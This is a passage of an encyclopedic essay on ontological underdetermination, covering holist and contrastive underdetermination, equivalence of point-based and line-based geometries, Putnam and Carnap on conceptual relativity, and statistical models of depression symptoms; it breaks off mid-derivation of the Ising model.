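# Ontological underdetermination: when evidence supports several conceptual schemes equally well

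## How evidence can leave the choice of concepts open

Ontological underdetermination occurs when all the evidence supports two or more conceptual schemes equally well. A conceptual scheme is the set of objects, kinds and relations that someone uses to describe a subject. A doctor's list of diseases is part of one, and so is a physicist's inventory of particles, fields and forces. Ontological underdetermination is a problem in the philosophy of science, where it grew out of an older and better-known problem about theories.

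The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, which would have cost $12. But the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The total underdetermines the purchase because it leaves these four possibilities open. Correlations in science often leave several explanations open in the same way. If children who play violent video games are rougher on the playground, the games may cause the roughness, rough children may prefer the games, or something else, such as bullying, may cause both.

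### Which belief to revise, which theory to accept

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two different problems. One, holist underdetermination, is about what to give up when a prediction fails. Around the turn of the twentieth century, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out that no prediction follows from a hypothesis alone. A physicist derives the prediction from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and much other physics. When the prediction fails, at least one of these premises is false, but the experiment does not show which.

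Duhem's example was Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. If light is a stream of particles, it should travel faster in water than in air, and if it is a wave, more slowly. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this result counted against the particle theory and its accompanying assumptions taken together, and that physicists who wanted to keep the particles could have done so by revising other assumptions. Astronomers have also had to choose which assumption to give up. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, Adams and Leverrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

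In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that beliefs form a web that touches experience only at the edges, so a person can keep any belief by making large enough changes elsewhere in the web, if need be by dismissing a conflicting observation as a hallucination.

Contrastive underdetermination occurs when the evidence supports several rival theories equally well, leaving open which to accept. In the usual analogy, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and adding a point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher who thinks science should aim only at getting the observable facts right, gave a physical example from Newton's mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.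 Such a tie may be transient, lasting only until someone collects the right evidence, or it may survive all possible evidence.

The choice between schemes resembles the contrastive problem more than the holist one. Holism is still relevant, because someone attached to a scheme can usually blame a bad fit on the measurements.

### From theories to schemes

The four guesses about the shopping bag give different numbers, but all of them are about apples and oranges. Suppose someone opens the bag and finds two oranges and six apples. People who agree on everything they see may still describe the contents differently. One counts eight pieces of fruit. Another counts two navel oranges, four Galas and two Braeburns, and a third sorts the ripe from the unripe. Looking harder into the bag will not show them which description to use, because they already agree about what is in it.

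Some of these schemes differ in granularity, or how finely they divide their subject. Scheme *P* refines scheme *Q* if every category in *P* lies inside some category in *Q*. Fruit varieties refine fruit species, for example, since every Gala is an apple. The coarser description can be recovered from the finer one, but not the other way around. Ripeness and species cut across each other, so neither refines the other. Knowing that a fruit is ripe does not tell us whether it is an apple.

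The number of possible schemes grows very fast with the number of objects. There are 4,140 ways to sort eight distinct pieces of fruit into piles. Brzović (2018) writes in *Natural Kinds* that there may be innumerable ways to sort objects, and that people commonly assume one group of classifications is privileged. Realism about kinds is a strong form of that assumption, on which the world itself has divisions and a correct scheme must match them.

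Schemes can also disagree about which objects there are to classify. In the 1920s Cartan and Friedrichs constructed a theory that yields the same motions as Newton's theory of gravitation but explains them by the curvature of spacetime instead of a gravitational field. Successive theories of heat provide a similar example. Caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, accounted for a wide range of thermal phenomena, but that success did not settle what kinds of things the world contains. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) stresses that when kinetic theory replaced caloric theory, it brought new kinds of things as well as better predictions.

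Philosophers of physics use the term "ontological underdetermination" more narrowly, for a single quantum formalism that admits incompatible accounts of what exists. Quantum mechanics often describes a system as a superposition, a sum of states that would ordinarily exclude each other. Arroyo and Arenhart (2020), in *Floating free from physics*, describe a photon that meets a half-silvered mirror and may end up in either of two detectors. Its state is

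|ψ⟩ = (1/√2)|ψ₁⟩ + (1/√2)|ψ₂⟩,

which gives each detector a probability of one half. Suppose one reads the sum literally, so that both outcomes occur. On the many-worlds account the world then branches; on the many-minds account the observer's mind does. The formula and the probabilities are the same for both.

Arenhart, Arroyo and Melo (2025), in *Disentangling scientific realism from anti-exceptionalism*, distinguish four levels of disagreement and place this one at the second. Physicists and philosophers can disagree about (1) the dynamics, and thus the interpretation; (2) what exists according to one interpretation; (3) the nature of those things, such as whether particles are individuals; and (4) the logic that suits them. Arroyo and de Ronde (2022), in *Realistic from Far but Far from Realism*, list seven realist readings of the standard formalism alone.

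*The sky is blue, and other reasons quantum mechanics is not underdetermined* (2022) rejects the claim that the evidence supports the many-worlds approach and its two main competitors equally well. It also briefly expresses the hope that a philosophy centred on structure would dissolve some disputes about what the quantum formalism describes. In its wider sense, which includes questions of classification and granularity, ontological underdetermination also arises where there is no formalism, as with bird species and psychiatric diagnoses.

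### What the problem is not

Underdetermination differs from plain ignorance, which more data would remove. The particle and wave theories of light competed for generations until the white spot experiment favoured the wave theory by showing the bright spot it predicts at the centre of a disc's shadow. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, however. *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) discusses models whose predictions differ, but by amounts that can be arbitrarily small. More data would separate such models in principle but may never do so in practice.

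Ontological underdetermination is different from vagueness, which occurs within a single conceptual scheme. For example, "ripe" is vague because there is no exact hour at which a pear becomes ripe. Rival schemes can differ even when each is precise. Calendar months and lunar months both have definite beginnings, but they divide the year differently.

A tie between several schemes does not mean that all schemes are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts a grouping of all samples of zinc with one that puts together Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. Most of the 4,140 ways to sort the fruit are of no use to anyone, but a few can be equally good and better than all the rest. Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, made a related complaint about the debate over theories, that its more dramatic conclusions treat every logically possible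 response to the evidence as reasonable. A tie between schemes also does not by itself establish conceptual relativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on relativism describes as the doctrine that what exists is relative to a scheme.

A general rule for rejecting the bad schemes, though, is surprisingly hard to give. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain future time and blue otherwise. Every green emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". One possible reason to prefer "green" is that green is a natural property and grue is not, but *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) expresses doubt that anyone can explain why "quark", a central concept in physics, is more natural than many grue-like concepts. If "natural" just means "appears in generalisations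 that hold up", it cannot be used to choose which generalisations to trust beforehand.

### Four senses of "equally good"

People who call two schemes equally good may mean quite different things, and what would settle the matter depends on which they mean.

People who say that evidence supports several conceptual schemes equally well may mean that the schemes are intertranslatable. This means that a rule can turn each statement of one scheme into a statement of the other, in either direction, and preserve its truth. For example, one neighbour might describe a straight fence as a row of posts and another might describe it as a row of panels. "The third panel is loose" becomes "the fence is loose between the third and fourth posts", and "the fourth post leans" becomes "the fence leans where the third panel meets the fourth". Each neighbour can state every fact about the fence that the other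 can, so they have little to argue about except which description is more convenient.

Two models are observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities to everything that people can observe without intervening. This is a weaker condition than also agreeing about the results of interventions. Suppose the lamp in the hall and the lamp on the porch come on together every evening. One tenant thinks the porch lamp has a sensor that responds to light from the hall, and another thinks a hidden timer switches both lamps. The two accounts contain different things, but the tenants could watch the lamps for years without finding evidence that favours either one. They could test the accounts by switching the hall lamp off by hand, because the porch lamp should then go off only if it has the sensor.

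Schemes can also be equally useful for one goal. A cook may find a jar as quickly with spices in alphabetical order as with spices grouped by cuisine. Neither arrangement can be translated into the other, because a spice's first letter does not determine its cuisine, and neither is a hypothesis about hidden mechanisms. A different goal or a bigger kitchen could make one arrangement more useful than the other.

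Finally, each scheme may be the best for a different goal. A family sorts its laundry by colour for washing it and by owner for putting it away. Which sorting is better depends on the task, and using the same one for both would mix whites with darks in the wash or put clothes in the wrong drawers.

In the spice and laundry examples, the evidence "supports" each scheme in a somewhat loose sense. It contradicts neither one, and once someone has specified a purpose, it can show how well each scheme serves that purpose.

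### Norton's objection

There is no general proof that evidence always leaves the choice of concepts open. Some writers on science have assumed something close to this about theories, namely that every theory has a rival that all possible evidence supports at least as well. The philosopher of science John Norton disputes this in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (2003). He traces the thesis to a thin account of induction, on which evidence supports a theory whenever the theory entails the evidence. On that account, evidence that supports a theory *T* equally supports *T* & *X*, where *X* is any arbitrary addition. It also equally supports standard geology and a geology in which the world came into being in 4004 BC complete with its fossils. Yet nothing in the fossils supports 4004 BC over any other date, whereas standard geology uses them to date whole eras.

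Better accounts of induction demand more. Some require that the evidence would very likely have been absent if the hypothesis were false, others that the hypothesis be the best explanation available. Probabilistic accounts compare degrees of belief, by a rule that one can write as

P(*T*|*E*) / P(*T′*|*E*) = [P(*E*|*T*) / P(*E*|*T′*)] × [P(*T*) / P(*T′*)].

If both theories entail the evidence *E*, the first ratio on the right equals 1, and the odds between the theories do not change. Norton acknowledges that no number of observations will shift belief between two such hypotheses. The probabilistic account therefore avoids a tie only if the starting odds were unequal, and a defender of those odds must give some reason for them. This is a weakness in the objection, at least for theories that actually have the same consequences.

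His other argument concerns the stock examples of equivalent theories. To prove in a few pages that two theories have the same observable consequences, a philosopher has to match up their structures. Theories that match so closely may well be one theory in two notations, perhaps with an unnecessary part added to one. Matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two early forms of quantum theory, can be translated into each other without loss. Lorentz's electrodynamics becomes Einstein's special relativity once one discards its undetectable state of absolute rest.

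That second argument also applies well to conceptual schemes, so it is worth looking for a translation before declaring a deep disagreement about what exists. The argument about induction applies less well, because concepts such as "apple" and "orange" are neither true nor false. Evidence bears only on claims that use these concepts, or on a realist's further claim that the world is divided into exactly these kinds. Norton also argues only against the thesis that underdetermination is universal. He grants that it can arise in particular cases, and a dispute over diagnoses, for example, requires only one such case.

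Norton applies the same caution to those who say that social causes settle what the evidence leaves open. The sociologist David Bloor held that the world cannot determine a system of classification for science, and that the collective decisions of the system's users make it stable. Norton thinks such a claim needs evidence from the particular case, not just a general argument.

### Simplicity and the other virtues

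The other popular way to break a tie is to appeal to theoretical virtues. Quine named simplicity, familiarity, scope and fecundity. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, adds explanatory power, coherence with other theories, novel predictions and a lack of ad hoc patches. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory with these qualities is more likely to be true or only more convenient. Tulodziecki argues that even virtues that did lead to truth would seldom settle a live controversy, because theories are serious contenders only if they have some virtues, and so scientists rarely choose between a theory that has them and one that lacks them.

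A further difficulty is that a scheme can be simple in one way and complex in another. Adding categories lengthens its list of kinds but usually shortens its list of exceptions. *On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) discusses how to decide what exists. According to Sacramento State's course notes, *“On What There Is” by W.V. Quine*, Quine found simplicity ambiguous when comparing a scheme of sense experiences with a scheme of physical objects. Experiences are more basic in the order of knowledge, while objects are more basic in physics, and Quine recommended tolerance and an experimental spirit.

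Norton suggests that simplicity sometimes works because it stands in for facts about the case. A doctor who prefers one diagnosis to two is relying on the rarity of both diseases. Where the diseases are common, as they may be among the very old, the doctor no longer has that reason to prefer one diagnosis. Virtues such as simplicity can help someone choose a scheme for a purpose. It is harder to tell whether they also show that the scheme matches the world, and the answer depends on which background facts the virtue stands in for.

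Philosophers who agree on little else thus recommend judging each case separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that new instruments and background knowledge can break any tie between theories, so anyone who claims a tie must establish it case by case. Norton reaches the same view from the study of induction, and Tulodziecki from the history of the virtues. Conceptual schemes give a further reason to do this, because disputes between them differ in what could settle them. Translation would end the neighbours' dispute about the fence but not the one about the laundry. The tenants could settle their argument by using the light switch, but no similar test is available for the spice rack.

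## Geometry from points or from lines

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who turned against a strong form of realism in the late 1970s, imagined a world containing only three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people would count three objects, but a follower of certain Polish logicians would count seven, because these logicians held that any objects taken together make up a further object, their sum. The four additional objects are *a*+*b*, *a*+*c*, *b*+*c* and *a*+*b*+*c*. In general, a world of *n* individuals would contain 2ⁿ − 1 objects on this view, since each individual is either in a given sum or out of it, and leaving them all out does not yield an object.

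Putnam held that neither count is correct apart from a way of speaking, and he called this phenomenon conceptual relativity. Whether or not he was right, the two ways of speaking are closer than the numbers suggest. Suppose *a* and *b* are red and *c* is blue. Each party can restate the other's claims:

| Someone who counts only individuals | Someone who also counts sums |
|---|---|
| There are exactly three objects. | Exactly three objects have no smaller parts. |
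| There are exactly seven ways to choose one or more objects. | There are exactly seven objects. |
| Some object is red and some object is blue. | Some object is partly red and partly blue. |

A restatement that mentions only individuals avoids the possible suspicion that "ways to choose" brings the sums back under another name. An ordered list of three individuals, with repeats allowed, can stand for a sum, so that (*a*, *b*, *b*) stands for *a*+*b*. There are 27 such lists. Two lists count as the same when they contain the same individuals. Three lists repeat a single individual, and each forms its own group. Eighteen lists contain exactly two different individuals and fall into three groups of six. The remaining six contain all three and form one group. This gives seven groups, one for each sum.

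This method works only if there is an upper limit on the number of individuals. If there were infinitely many, no list of fixed length could stand for every sum, and the person who counts only individuals would have to talk about sets or use plural phrases such as "some individuals".

### Building lines from points and points from lines

Putnam and Nelson Goodman also used a more familiar example. School geometry has both points and lines, but mathematicians can do without one or the other. Alfred Tarski published axioms for Euclidean geometry in 1959 that mention only points, and Schwabhäuser and Szczerba published axioms in 1975 that mention only lines. Hans Halvorson's chapter *Semantic Metalogic Redux* uses a diagram of five points and six lines to show why these versions look incompatible. Someone who recognises only points counts five things in it, while someone who recognises only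 lines counts six.

A square with both its diagonals fits this description. The full lines through its four sides and two diagonals cross only at the four corners and the centre.

The point version has a basic relation, colinearity, which holds between three points when, as most people would put it, some line passes through all of them. The lines of the diagram can be constructed from ordered pairs of distinct points, of which its five points give 20. Each pair fixes a line, but several pairs may fix the same one, so (*p*, *q*) and (*r*, *s*) belong to the same group whenever *p* and *q* are each colinear with *r* and *s*. Each diagonal has three points, which give six pairs, and each side has two points, which give two pairs. The 20 pairs therefore form six groups, and these groups serve as the lines. A point lies on a line if it belongs to one of the pairs in that line's group.

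The construction of points from lines is similar. The line version has a relation that holds between three lines when they all pass through one point; Halvorson calls such lines compunctual. There are 36 ordered pairs of lines. Six of them repeat a line and four consist of parallel sides, which leaves 26 pairs of lines that cross. Two of these pairs, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), belong to the same group when *w*, *x* and *y* are compunctual and *w*, *x* and *z* are too. Three lines pass through each corner, so each corner accounts for six pairs, and the centre accounts for the last two. The five groups serve as the points.

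These constructions also supply a rule for translating statements. Playfair's axiom, in its usual form, concerns a line *x* and a point *p* that is not on it, and asserts that some line through *p* never meets *x*. The philosopher Alex LeBrun writes it out in both languages (LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*). In terms of points, it becomes: given three points *p*, *q* and *r* that are not colinear, there is a point *s* such that no point colinear with *p* and *s* is colinear with *q* and *r*. In terms of lines, it becomes: if *w*, *x* and *z* are not compunctual, then some line *y* never crosses *x* but is compunctual with *w* and *z*. (Here *w* and *z* have to cross, since their crossing stands in for *p*.)

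The axiom is true of the whole plane but false of the six-line diagram, because both lines through the centre meet every side. Both translations are also false of the diagram, as they should be.

Not every arrangement of points and lines allows this. If a sixth point is added halfway along one side of the square, only one line passes through it, so no pair of crossing lines picks it out and the line language cannot mention it. The point language has the opposite problem, because its rule for constructing lines produces a line that is not in the arrangement, through the new point and the centre. Halvorson's chapter therefore states conditions. For points to suffice, any two points must lie on exactly one common line and every line must contain at least two points. For lines to suffice, any two lines must share at most one point, and every point must lie on at least two lines. The ordinary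 plane meets all these conditions.

The diagram also concerns only which points lie on which lines. Euclid's geometry includes distances and angles, and both versions need more vocabulary to describe them.

### Definitions that introduce new objects

Logicians have several standards for when two theories amount to the same thing. The strictest is logical equivalence: two theories are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same structures. Theories with different vocabularies can never meet this standard, even when the difference is trivial. One mathematician might describe the order of the numbers with "less than" and another with "less than or equal to". Nobody thinks they disagree, since each can define the other's term:

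*x* ≤ *y* if and only if *x* < *y* or *x* = *y*;
*x* < *y* if and only if *x* ≤ *y* and *x* ≠ *y*.

Definitional equivalence covers such cases. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if they become logically equivalent when each is enlarged with definitions of the terms that only the other has. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give three reasons for thinking that adding definitions adds no content. Each structure in which the old theory is true allows exactly one interpretation of the new terms. The enlarged theory has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. And every formula with the new terms is equivalent to one without them.

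Definitional equivalence is too narrow a standard for geometry. An ordinary definition gives a new name to some of the objects already under discussion, or to a relation between them, but it cannot add objects. Definitionally equivalent theories therefore have equally many objects. The diagram has five points and six lines, so a theory whose objects are the points cannot be definitionally equivalent to one whose objects are the lines.

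Morita equivalence relaxes the standard by permitting definitions of new sorts of object. Barrett and Halvorson allow four ways to construct them: forming ordered pairs of old objects, combining two old sorts into one, selecting the old objects that meet some condition, and grouping old objects and treating each group as a single thing. Two theories are Morita equivalent if they become logically equivalent after one or more rounds of such definitions on each side.

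Constructing lines from points used three of the four kinds of step: forming pairs of points, selecting the pairs whose points are distinct, and grouping the pairs that fix the same line. Forming lists of the individuals in Putnam's world involves the same kinds of step, and selecting the objects that have no smaller parts recovers the individuals. So in a world of exactly three individuals, the two ways of counting also belong to Morita equivalent theories.

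The three reasons for thinking that definitions add no content also apply here, with one complication. The sentence "this line passes through that point" has no direct counterpart in a language without lines. A translator must first specify which pair of points stands for the line, information that Barrett and Halvorson call a code. The rest of the sentence can then be translated.

Barrett and Halvorson's *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity* (2016) shows that geometry with points and geometry with lines are, in a precise sense, equally correct. As Halvorson's chapter presents the result, any theory of points and lines that meets the conditions for points is Morita equivalent to a theory of points alone, and any that meets the conditions for lines is Morita equivalent to a theory of lines alone.

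A simpler test of equivalence, which ignores sorts and only requires a translation in each direction, is too weak. *Theories Are Not Partially Ordered* (Barrett and Halvorson 2020) describes two theories on which exactly one object exists. The first has an endless list of properties, *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., and leaves open which of them the object has. The second has a similar list, *q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂, ..., and adds the rule that if the object has *q*₀, it has all the others.

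One can translate the first theory into the second by replacing each *p*ᵢ with *q*ᵢ₊₁, and the second into the first by replacing each *q*ᵢ with "*p*₀ or *p*ᵢ". Both translations take theorems to theorems and non-theorems to non-theorems. But *p*₁ translates to *q*₂, which translates back to "*p*₀ or *p*₂", a different claim from *p*₁. No other pair of translations would solve this problem, because in the second theory the single statement that the object has *q*₀ settles everything about it, whereas any statement in the first theory mentions only finitely many properties and leaves the rest open. Translations show that two theories have the same content only if translating a statement and then translating it back preserves its meaning, as the translations between points and lines do.

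The formal results have two further limits. First, logicians designed these standards for theories in a precise logical language, and few physical theories come in that form. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018), a survey by James Weatherall, leaves open how to apply the standards to the rest. Second, theories can have the same form but different meanings. "Some *F*s are not *G*s" has the same logical form whether it concerns swans that are not white or metals that are not solid. *On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) makes this point about pairs of physical theories that count as logically equivalent but disagree once interpreted. For geometry, then, one also has to assume that the groups of point pairs fairly represent what the other side means by "lines". That assumption is plausible, because the groups behave exactly as lines do, but the theorem does not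 prove it.

### Whether anything is left to disagree about

Goodman and Putnam used geometry to argue against metaphysical realism, the view that what exists does not depend on how anyone describes it. Halvorson's chapter sets out their argument roughly as follows. One person can describe the plane correctly by speaking only of points, and another by speaking only of lines. The first is committed to points and not lines, and the second to the reverse. Since both are right and they disagree about what exists, there is no fact about what exists.

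Goodman thought that the world has no ready-made description and that many versions of it can be right. Putnam came to agree, but insisted that this does not make every version right or make rightness subjective. In one of his examples, a physicist may identify a chair with a region of spacetime, the fields in that region, or a collection of portions of the histories of molecules. Putnam saw no reason to call any one of these the way things are in themselves.

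Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, had already offered a less dramatic view in 1950. He compared adopting a way of talking about some kind of thing to adopting a set of rules, which he called a linguistic framework. Within the framework of points and lines, the rules settle whether a line passes through two given points. Carnap held that whether lines *really* exist, apart from every framework, is not a factual question. The only sensible related question is whether to use the framework, and the answer depends on how convenient and fruitful it is. Quine objected that this view needs a sharp boundary between adopting rules of language and accepting beliefs about the world, and he doubted that there was one. The objection has little force for points and lines, because a person who switches languages only has to reword their beliefs about the plane.

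Realists have usually answered the argument from geometry by accepting that the two theories disagree and denying that both can be correct at the most fundamental level. Halvorson's chapter attributes this response to Theodore Sider and Peter van Inwagen, and points out the drawback that one of the theories would be correct but nobody would ever find out which.

Barrett and Halvorson instead deny that the theories disagree. Everything mentioned in one theory can be constructed in the other, so in their view both require the world to be the same way. On this view, having two correct descriptions gives no more reason to doubt that there is an objective world than having both French and German does.

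This seems a good answer to the argument from geometry, which depends on a conflict between the two theories. Part of Putnam's claim survives, however, because there may well be no answer to how many *things* the diagram contains. LeBrun recalls the logician Gottlob Frege's remark that "how many?" has no answer for a pack of cards until someone specifies cards (52), suits (4) or packs (1). Speakers of either language can say that the diagram contains five points and six lines, so one can give up on a count of things in general without giving up on facts about the plane.

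LeBrun thinks the equivalence undermines a popular method for working out what a theory is committed to. The method, which goes back to Quine, is to list the kinds of thing that must exist according to the theory's sentences of the form "there is an *F*". It yields points for the point theory and lines for the line theory. But if the theories are equivalent, they ought to have the same commitments. So one has to reject the method, deny that the theories are equivalent, or deny that they are about different things.

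Applying the method to a larger theory that includes both points and lines does not help, because one can use the same kinds of definition to add triangles, pairs of parallels, and so on without end. Keeping only what the two theories share does not help either, since they have no kind of object in common.

Barrett and Halvorson would say that the theories are not about different things. LeBrun replies that this would ruin paraphrase, a favourite tool of metaphysicians. Philosophers who do not believe in holes sometimes replace "there is a hole in the cheese" with "there is a perforation in the cheese" and conclude that they are not committed to holes. If each way of talking can be translated smoothly into the other, the two are definitionally equivalent, and on Barrett and Halvorson's view the paraphrase has not removed the commitment. LeBrun considers this a serious drawback for followers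 of the method, though he suspects that Barrett and Halvorson would welcome it. They probably should, because a philosopher who accepts a translation of every sentence that the believer in holes accepts disagrees with that believer less than the paraphrase suggests.

LeBrun also argues that adopting the stricter standard of definitional equivalence would not save the method. His example is an electrical network, which one can describe by a potential at each node or by a field along each wire. This argument is less convincing because definitionally equivalent theories must have equally many objects, and a network may have four nodes and six wires.

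### Davidson, Hirsch and Sider

Donald Davidson, another American philosopher, doubted that talk of different conceptual schemes made sense. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he associated a scheme with a set of languages that translate into one another. Speakers with different schemes would then need languages that do not. But if nothing in a stranger's noises translates into our language, it is unclear why we should think that the stranger is speaking at all. Partial failures of translation do not help the defender of schemes either. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they share most of our beliefs, and when some sentences still cannot be translated, nothing determines whether the stranger has different concepts or only different opinions.

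By Davidson's criterion, the languages of points and lines express a single scheme. If a scheme is instead a stock of objects, kinds and relations, they express two, which differ in what a speaker starts from and what a speaker constructs. The choice of definition matters little. The other half of the dilemma matters more, because many rival classifications do fail to translate. For example, sorting spices alphabetically does not translate into sorting them by cuisine. But an English speaker can describe both arrangements and say exactly how they differ. Davidson allows for such contrasts in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, where he accepts that different points of view make sense as long as there is a common system in which to plot them. His argument applies only to schemes so different that nobody could compare them.

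Putnam is more open to criticism. He held that the question of what objects exist makes sense only within some scheme, a position he called internal realism. *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content* argues that the position is largely unsatisfactory because it rests on the idea of a scheme. The points-and-lines example does not answer this objection, since a user of either language can state all the facts about the plane.

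Eli Hirsch, whom LeBrun groups with the modern followers of Carnap, holds that a dispute about what exists is verbal if each side ought to grant that the other speaks the truth in its own language. The dispute between Putnam's two counters is verbal by this test. The one who says "three" can take the other's "object" to mean "individual or sum of individuals", which makes "seven" true. The one who says "seven" can take the other to mean objects without smaller parts, which makes "three" true. They could still argue about the word "object", but not about anything in the three-individual world.

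Sider disagrees. He thinks languages can differ in how well they match the world's structure even when they can express all the same facts. "Green" seems to mark a real similarity that "grue" does not, though one can define either word in terms of the other. Sider extends this thought to "there is". If one meaning of this phrase fits reality better than its competitors, a debate about sums is about what exists in that sense, and showing that each side can translate the other's claims does not settle it.

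LeBrun discusses a related view defended by Jill North, a philosopher of physics. North holds that two theories may be "informationally equivalent", so that one can recover the same scientific facts from either, while one of them gives a more direct picture of physical reality. LeBrun objects that philosophers should not claim that theories differ in truth when the evidence and methods of science reveal no such difference. This is a good objection to someone who accepts the point theory as true and rejects the line theory as false, but it is weaker against someone who accepts both as true and thinks one of them more revealing.

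Such a person has no way to find out which one that is. No observation could help, since the two theories have the same consequences. Simplicity does not help much either. Two distinct points always fix a line, while two distinct lines fix a point only if they are not parallel, so the construction from points has one exception fewer, but it would be rash to conclude from this that space consists of points. Some philosophers still treat related questions as substantive. *Physical Geometry and Fundamental Metaphysics* (Dorr 2010) discusses a project of Tim Maudlin's that includes a hypothesis about the fundamental geometric structure of reality, in which lines have a basic role. Maudlin offers lines as an alternative to the "open sets" of standard topology, not to points, but he has the same ambition that Carnap thought empty.

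### Were the rivals one theory all along?

If the theories of points and lines have the same content, there is no choice between them for evidence to settle. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) examine this response in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*. A scientist faced with two theories that seem to have equal support might suspend judgement, pick one as an article of faith, or look for better standards that favour one of them. The identical rivals response is to say that there is only one theory in two formulations, as anyone would say of a biochemistry textbook and its German translation.

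Norton argues that theories with provably identical predictions are probably variants of one theory, which would make the response appropriate in almost every case. Frost-Arnold and Magnus think the response has a drawback that is not apparent in the textbook example. Outside trivial cases, two theories become identical only after someone discards part of what they seem to describe.

Their main example is from Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity. According to the physics of the time, when a magnet moves past a wire loop, an electric field arises around the magnet and drives a current in the loop. When the loop moves past the magnet instead, no such field arises, but an electromotive force in the loop produces the same current. A physicist who believed in absolute motion could have concluded that one of these descriptions was true and that nobody could tell which. Galileo took that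 attitude to passengers below deck who cannot tell whether their ship is moving. Einstein concluded that both descriptions were of a single situation, which required him to give up absolute motion.

Removing something from a theory is risky, because later physics may need it again. Bohmian mechanics, a rival approach to quantum theory, requires absolute velocities, and if physicists came to accept it, Einstein's decision to do without them would look like a mistake. Frost-Arnold and Magnus conclude that there is no general rule for when to treat two theories as the same, but they advise against it if there is reason to expect that future observations will distinguish them. Two models of depression that fit the same observations but predict different results of treatment therefore do not count as the same theory. Frost-Arnold and Magnus also advise against it if the disputed item is useful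 for developing the theory further.

The history of quantum mechanics shows how loosely scientists have applied the response. Physicists began to treat wave mechanics and matrix mechanics as one theory in 1926. According to work by F. A. Muller that Frost-Arnold and Magnus cite, the two did not yet have even the same observable consequences. John von Neumann later found a general formalism that included successors of both. So the clean translation that Norton mentions holds between the later versions, and the physicists of 1926 identified the theories before they were justified in doing so. The mistake was fruitful, but it too required physicists to give something up, in this case Schrödinger's picture of particles as vibrating lumps of charged matter.

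The response requires giving up comparatively little in geometry. Each theory provides for both points and lines, so we can keep both and drop only the further claim that one is basic and the other is constructed from it. Realists of Sider's kind want to keep that claim. As long as the conditions for translating between the theories hold, no instrument could detect whether points or lines are basic. But those conditions are themselves claims about space. If physicists ever had reason to believe in a point that lies on only one line, like the sixth mark on the square, the theory of lines alone could not represent it, and the two geometries would become rivals.

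## Depression as a hidden disease or as symptoms that cause each other

People with depression often sleep badly, tire easily, have trouble concentrating and feel worthless. These problems occur together far more often than they would by chance. The traditional explanation is that the disorder causes them all, much as one infection causes both a fever and a cough. Over the past two decades, a number of psychologists have proposed instead that the symptoms cause each other. Insomnia leads to tiredness, tiredness to poor concentration, and poor concentration to worry, which keeps the person awake. This network account does not require an underlying disease. The symptoms might also be unrelated in the population and go together only among the people studied, because having the symptoms affects who gets studied.

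The three accounts of depression disagree about what happens to the other symptoms when a treatment removes one, so they are not just different ways of stating the same facts, as points and lines are for the plane. But they can be observationally equivalent, like the tenants' two accounts of the porch lamp. In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) prove that a standard statistical model of each account gives the same probability to every combination of symptoms.

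### The same frequencies from three mechanisms

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnetic particles that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. To apply it to symptoms, let *x*ᵢ be +1 if a person has symptom *i* and −1 if not. As Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016), in *Network Psychometrics*, write it, the probability of a whole pattern of symptoms is

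p(*x*) = (1/*Z*) exp(Σ τᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ ωᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ).

The number τᵢ measures how prone people are to symptom *i*, whatever other symptoms they have. The coupling ωᵢⱼ measures how strongly symptoms *i* and *j* tend to be both present or both absent. *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Take just two symptoms, insomnia and fatigue, each of which half the sample has. The formula reduces to

p(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∝ exp(*s* *x*₁*x*₂).

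If *s* = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 1.65 when the symptoms agree and 0.61 when they differ. Dividing by the total for all four patterns gives a probability of 0.3655 each for having both symptoms and having neither, and 0.1345 for each pattern with only one. The symptoms therefore agree with probability 0.73.

On the network account, the formula describes the mechanism directly. Each symptom makes the other more likely, and someone with insomnia has a 0.73 probability of also having fatigue.

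To get a common cause from the same formula, one has to remove the product *x*₁*x*₂. Since *x*₁² and *x*₂² always equal 1, the square of (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 is 0.5 + 0.5*x*₁*x*₂. So exp(0.5*x*₁*x*₂) is a constant times exp(*a*²), where *a* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. The mathematician Mark Kac pointed out that one can replace the exponential of any square with an integral:

exp(*a*²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2*a*θ − θ²) dθ.

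Putting in the value of *a* turns the expression inside the integral into

exp(θ*x*₁) × exp(θ*x*₂) × exp(−θ²).

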